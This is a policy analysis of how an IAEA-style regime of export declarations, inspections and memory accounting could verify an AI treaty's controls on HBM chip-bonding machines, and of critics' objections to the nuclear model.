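A network like Khan's would find bonders harder to supply than centrifuge parts. Scomi could make those parts from drawings on general-purpose machine tools, without knowing what they were for. A bonder that places chips to within a micrometre or two combines optics, motion control, heating and software that few companies have mastered, so a general workshop could not build one from drawings. Smugglers would be more likely to buy finished machines, perhaps used ones, and send them through dealers in countries that don't report. They would also need far fewer shipments, because a handful of bonders could supply memory for many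 thousands of AI chips a year, whereas Libya needed thousands of centrifuges.

The bigger difference is that Khan's network had to hide. A Chinese toolmaker that sells to a Chinese memory factory is doing what its government wants, and may announce the order to its shareholders. If China stayed out of the treaty, its toolmakers could also sell bonders abroad openly. The treaty could require member states to declare the machines they import from every source, including non-members. Those declarations would reveal purchases by honest or careless buyers, but to detect a state that meant to cheat, the verification body would have to rely on shipping records and intelligence, as in Libya's case.

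### Older and adapted tools

Some machines will always fall just outside the list, and how many depends on where negotiators set the thresholds. Basing the thresholds on what a commercial memory maker would accept would be a mistake, because a state might accept less. Reuters reports that CXMT is going ahead with its plans despite low yields because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory, and that some have paid several times the normal price through unofficial channels. A state that wanted chips for a secret AI project might tolerate even worse results, and so might make do with slower and less accurate bonders than any profitable factory would use.

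CXMT planned to stack its HBM3 by melting all the solder joints at once, as SK hynix does, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. An entry describing machines that complete the joint with heat and pressure might also miss a simpler bonder that a factory had adapted to tack the chips in place before the melt.

Negotiators could define part of the duty by use instead of lowering the thresholds for everyone. Any plant that handled HBM wafers would register all of its bonders and thinning tools, whatever their accuracy, while exporters would report individual machines only above the threshold. Toolmakers could also report yearly totals, by country, for models just below it. If one country's purchases of such models jumped from 10 to 80 in a year, the verification body could ask why before anyone rebuilt them for HBM. These measures would not reveal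 an adapted bonder in a plant that the state had never declared.

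## What inspectors could do about a mismatch

When two reports of the same shipment disagree, or a machine goes missing after delivery, a verification body needs the right to ask questions and, if the answers are inadequate, to visit. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA both rights. Its rules on questions would work for bonders with few changes, but its rules on visits rely partly on the traces that nuclear material leaves, and packaging tools leave nothing as distinctive.

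### From a letter to a visit

Goodman and Stern describe how the IAEA follows up a gap in a state's export reports. The official who handles that state may write to its government under Article 2.c, asking it to amplify or clarify its declaration, or under Article 4.d, which deals with questions and inconsistencies. If the IAEA thinks a visit is the right way to settle the matter, it may then request complementary access.

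The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) reproduces the model text, in which Article 2.c covers only information the state itself has provided. Suppose South Korea declares four bonders that the importing state never mentions. Under a copy of Article 2.c, the verification body could ask South Korea for the shipping papers, but it could not ask the importer to clarify a statement the importer never made. It would have to ask the importer about the inconsistency under a copy of Article 4.d. The protocol sets no deadline for answering either kind of request, although it gives a state 60 days to confirm an import.

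Article 4.d also protects the state by requiring the IAEA to let it explain a mismatch before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The IAEA may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance. The same rule would suit bonders well, since most mismatches would probably be clerical errors.

The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons and a list of planned activities. Visits take place during working hours, and the state may send escorts. At the location of an Annex II import, inspectors can look around, take samples, measure radiation, and examine production and shipping records. But Article 5.b gives access only to locations that the importing state identified when it confirmed the import, so it gives no access if the state says the equipment never arrived.

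In that case the IAEA can use Article 5.c, which covers any location it chooses. Inspectors there must first take environmental samples, such as soil, water or smears from surfaces. They may look around the location only if the samples don't resolve the question.

This order makes sense for uranium. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that routine inspections can detect even tiny traces of weapons material. A packaging plant would leave copper, solder and polishing residue, but many ordinary electronics factories probably leave the same traces. Under an unchanged copy of Article 5.c, inspectors could take samples from a suspect building and learn very little. An AI treaty should let them look for the machines before they take samples.

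| Step | Additional Protocol | Possible version for bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The state explains its own declaration, with no deadline | Exporter and importer both answer within 14 days |
| Question about an inconsistency | The state may explain before any visit, with no deadline | The state answers within 7 days |
| Visit to a location the importer has named | 24 hours' notice | 24 hours' notice, with a check of serial numbers and machine logs |
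| Visit to any other location | Samples first | A search for the machines first |

With these deadlines, inspectors could arrive 22 days after the first letter. In that time, one hidden bonder could stack the memory for about 2,000 accelerators, based on the middle case of the earlier production estimate.

Giving 24 hours' notice is a bigger problem for bonders than for uranium, because a state that removes its centrifuges overnight still has contaminated floors, while removing a bonder leaves no such trace. Two hours' notice would help, and the protocol already allows that, or less, for places on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting. The protocol also lets inspectors apply seals at nuclear sites, but it doesn't list seals among the activities at import locations. If an owner describes a bonder as a spare, a seal would be more useful than another inspection, because a broken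 seal at the next visit would show that someone had opened the machine.

Someone also has to decide which mismatches deserve a visit. The Additional Protocol says the IAEA shall not "mechanistically or systematically" verify what states declare. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose nearly the opposite for AI, after studying 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They want a new inspectorate whose monitoring network would include semiconductor export data, and anomalies in computing activity would automatically trigger challenge inspections. Under existing treaties, one state usually has to accuse another before a challenge inspection, and Andersson Sundén and her colleagues say states don't do this when a great power backs the suspect.

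Inspections could begin automatically when a state misses the deadline for answering a letter about a mismatch or gives an answer that the records contradict. This would keep the state's right to explain and spare other governments from having to make the accusation. Inspecting every mismatch would be unworkable if bonder reports disagreed as often as chemical ones do, because 300 exports would then produce 210 mismatches. If letters cleared up 95% of those, about ten would remain, and inspectors could visit them all.

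### What the IAEA already knows when it asks

A state can't conclude an Additional Protocol without a safeguards agreement. Mohamed ElBaradei, then a senior IAEA official, told the negotiators in January 1997 that the two documents had a "symbiotic" relationship. For example, the protocol has no clauses on settling disputes or on its own interpretation, so the agreement's clauses apply.

The IAEA also gets most of the facts under the agreement, through routine inspections and the state's accounts of its nuclear material. If another government reports selling the state equipment for reprocessing used fuel, the IAEA already knows how much used fuel the state has declared and where it is. Inspectors can ask whether any has moved.

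An AI verification body that had only export declarations might find a missing bonder in a crate, but it couldn't tell whether the state had memory wafers to use in it, or whether the crate had arrived the day before. The body would also need a basic agreement in which each state declared its packaging plants and its stocks of HBM and AI chips, regular inspections of those plants, and a procedure for disputes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would provide much of this through its monitoring of chip production.

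### Whether inspectors could count memory like uranium

The nuclear accounts start with a stocktake. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains, a facility counts and measures its nuclear material and lists the type, quantity, form and location, along with any changes since the last report. The IAEA combines these lists with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. In its simplest form, the sum is:

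**Unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

Krawec suggests an AI version in which companies would confidentially list the hardware in each data centre, including AI chips and HBM. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because nobody has the power to demand such lists.

Finished AI chips would fit the formula well, in some ways better than uranium does. They can be counted exactly and can carry serial numbers, whereas uranium in powder or gas form has to be measured, with some error. But a count that began with finished chips would miss any memory that a state diverted before final assembly, and the state would want an undeclared bonder to process that memory.

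Counting HBM is harder because so many stacks fail. A plant that receives 10,000 memory wafers a month, with 500 usable chips on each and 12 chips in a stack, can start about 417,000 stacks. If 70% work, it ships 292,000 and scraps 125,000. If the true figure is 72% but the plant reports 70%, it can divert about 8,300 working stacks a month and record them as scrap. An inspector might easily accept a discrepancy of two percentage points, but the diverted stacks would be enough for roughly 1,000 accelerators a month at eight stacks each.

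Inspectors could guard against this by requiring the plant to keep its scrap. The plant would then need to put 8,300 dummies in the pile, about one in every 15 stacks. If inspectors picked 44 stacks at random and could recognise a dummy, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Dummies would be hard to recognise if the plant built them from memory chips that had failed an earlier test, so inspectors would have to account for failed chips as well.

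Counting wafers as they leave the fab would be simpler, since 10,000 wafers are much easier to follow than five million chips. Inspectors could then compare the number of wafers delivered, stacks shipped or scrapped, and accelerators finished. They could account for memory nearly as strictly as for nuclear material, but only with inspectors or instruments inside some of the world's most secretive factories.

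The body would be least able to find out what a missing bonder meant where it had no accounts of memory, and there the missing bonder might be its only warning. Where such accounts existed, a missing bonder would matter less, because the body would know that no memory had gone missing with it.

### Who would have to open their doors

The IAEA's strongest powers apply to states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which measures of the protocol to accept, and some negotiators wanted to require them at least to consult the IAEA first. China and Russia had that requirement removed, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010).

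In May 1997, each of the five nuclear-weapon states told the IAEA Board what it would accept. France and the United Kingdom offered measures connected with states that had no nuclear weapons, including some complementary access. Russia and China made similar offers without complementary access. If China took the same position on an AI treaty, the verification body could write to Beijing about six missing bonders but could not send inspectors to look for them.

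The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2018) requires Britain to report exports of Annex II equipment only when they go to a state without nuclear weapons, and to confirm imports only when such a state has reported sending them. Neither rule requires Britain to report a sale of reactor equipment to the United States. An AI treaty that gave its leading powers the same exemption would not cover sales of packaging tools between the United States and China, the two countries other parties would most want to know about.

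Russia argued during the negotiation that inspecting the vast number of nuclear sites in the weapon states would cost too much. If an AI inspectorate left out the leading AI powers to save money, it would have little left to inspect.

The negotiation offers one encouraging precedent. Germany and Japan attached great importance to "a certain degree of parallelism" between their own commitments and those of the nuclear-weapon states. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus on the model protocol without the five states' offers. Countries with a lot to declare can evidently get the great powers to accept some commitments of their own. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands might have even more leverage, because an AI treaty would need their reports.

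Treaties in which rivals inspect each other may be a better precedent for the United States and China. In the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases, while treaties with many parties used an international body's inspectors in 47%. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

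This shows that great powers will accept very intrusive inspections if the other side accepts them too. Watching the gate of a packaging plant would be less conclusive, because a day's output of AI chips might fit in a van, while a banned missile needs a large truck. Still, American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's plants, and a neutral body could inspect everyone else's and keep the shared records.

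A right of access is also worth little if a state can refuse it without consequences. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Akash Wasil argued in Lawfare in 2024 that anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" must account for the difficulties the IAEA and the OPCW had in dealing with Iran, Syria and Russia. The parties to an AI treaty would do better to agree in advance what follows a refusal. Supplier states could, for example, suspend sales and servicing of bonders to the country until it let inspectors in. That would turn a declaration scheme into an export control, but only for a state that had broken the rules.

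### Keeping the declarations secret

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA's confidentiality rules to cover how staff handle information, their terms of employment, and what happens after an actual or alleged breach. The Board approves the rules and reviews them periodically. When the secretariat described its existing rules in March 1997, the Board broadly endorsed them but asked for them to be strengthened, and many members wanted outside experts involved.

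Some of the IAEA's methods would transfer easily. The IAEA hides the origin of environmental samples from the laboratories that analyse them, and a verification body could do the same with machine logs. Under Article 7, a state can also ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see on a site to protect trade secrets. These limits must not stop inspectors from resolving the question they came to investigate. In a packaging plant, the owner might cover the screens that show bonding temperatures while inspectors read the serial numbers.

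The harder problem is that the declarations would reveal sensitive information even if everybody followed the rules. Besides alerting competitors to a factory's expansion, a complete register would show a rival government how many AI chips the country could package in an emergency, which plants it depends on, and which buildings house the scarce machines. With a few hundred machines in a handful of plants, the register would be close to a list of targets. Some strategists already expect rival powers to sabotage AI projects they fear, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A packaging plant could be a tempting alternative target because its tools take so long to replace.

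Daley thinks in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that this tension could defeat AI verification generally. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand closer inspection, and this increases the state's fear of espionage. Better analysis by AI doesn't necessarily help, because the tools that detect cheating can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, including data a state handed over years earlier.

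Daley gives the example of the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt, and how much spying, each government would tolerate, and did not come from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators of an AI treaty could end up haggling in the same way over how many missing bonders justify an inspection.

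Daley proposes monitoring that confirms compliance without exposing the secret and lets the inspected state check what was collected and kept. Export declarations suit this better than most kinds of AI monitoring because matching them takes very little information. The exporter and importer could each use the same secret key to turn a bonder's serial number into a code, and send the body only the codes. If the exporter sent 40 codes and the importer sent only 36 of them, the body would ask for details of the other four and would never learn the serial numbers of the 36 that matched.

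The site registers could work similarly. Each state would deposit an encrypted register that it couldn't alter, and would unlock the entry for a particular machine only when the body had a question about it. This would prevent a state from inventing an address after being asked. It would also stop the body from noticing patterns on its own, such as an unusual number of bonders in one small plant, so negotiators would give up some ability to detect cheating in return for secrecy.

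Even with encryption, the number of codes would show roughly how fast a country was expanding, and intelligence agencies could combine that with satellite images and company announcements. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a determined state.

### The dispute over the IAEA as a model

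Many critics reject the IAEA as a model for governing AI. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argues that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of, and that it is less clear how AI could cause a catastrophe than how nuclear weapons could. Afina and Lewis add that AI is intangible and general-purpose, so controlling a material could not contain it. They prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for AI products and an international scientific panel.

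Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the most detailed case against the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only because its members control something nobody else can get. Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies can in time learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce how many chips a given system needs. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

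Krawec breaks the IAEA down into 24 verification tools, without taking a side on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI". For each tool, Krawec considers how it might apply to AI, whether that is technically possible, whether it needs several governments, who would support it, and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three tools more fully. A public database of open-source information, which could include shipments of computing hardware, gets a high rating because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a middling rating, and hardware inventories get a low one.

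This is a more useful way to approach export declarations, because an objection to the agency as a whole may not apply to one of its forms. It has limits, though. Krawec's version of voluntary reporting has AI developers publishing more about their models, which is very different from governments reporting sales of machines. Krawec also writes that states with an Additional Protocol report formally once a year. That is true of most of their declarations, but Article 3.d requires quarterly export reports. The voluntary scheme therefore has a smaller speed advantage for exports than the paper suggests.

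| Objection | Does it apply to export declarations for packaging tools? |
|---|---|
| States disagree about the threat | Yes, for a compulsory scheme. A few suppliers could still run a trial |
| AI leaves no measurable traces | Yes, for visits to undeclared sites. Comparing two reports needs no traces |
| AI is software that anyone can copy | Only indirectly. Declarations follow machines and would not show where a model had spread |
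| AI has no scarce input like plutonium | Partly. HBM bonders are scarce for now, but they have ordinary uses |
| Smugglers evade controls | Yes. A smuggler's sale produces no honest export report |
| Suppliers' dominance is temporary | Yes. A tool that a country makes for itself never crosses a border |
| Export cartels encourage substitutes | Much less. A declaration refuses no sale |
| The value of AI is gradual | Partly. A few hidden chips matter less than one hidden bomb, which gives inspectors more room for error |

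Horowitz and Kahn's argument about temporary dominance is the most serious objection. They direct it at schemes that deny technology, but a reporting scheme has the same weakness. Their point about better algorithms also weakens the case for reporting, though less obviously. If a dangerous system needed a tenth as many chips, a tenth of the diverted memory would be enough, and a verification body that had been right to ignore a single missing bonder would have to look for it.
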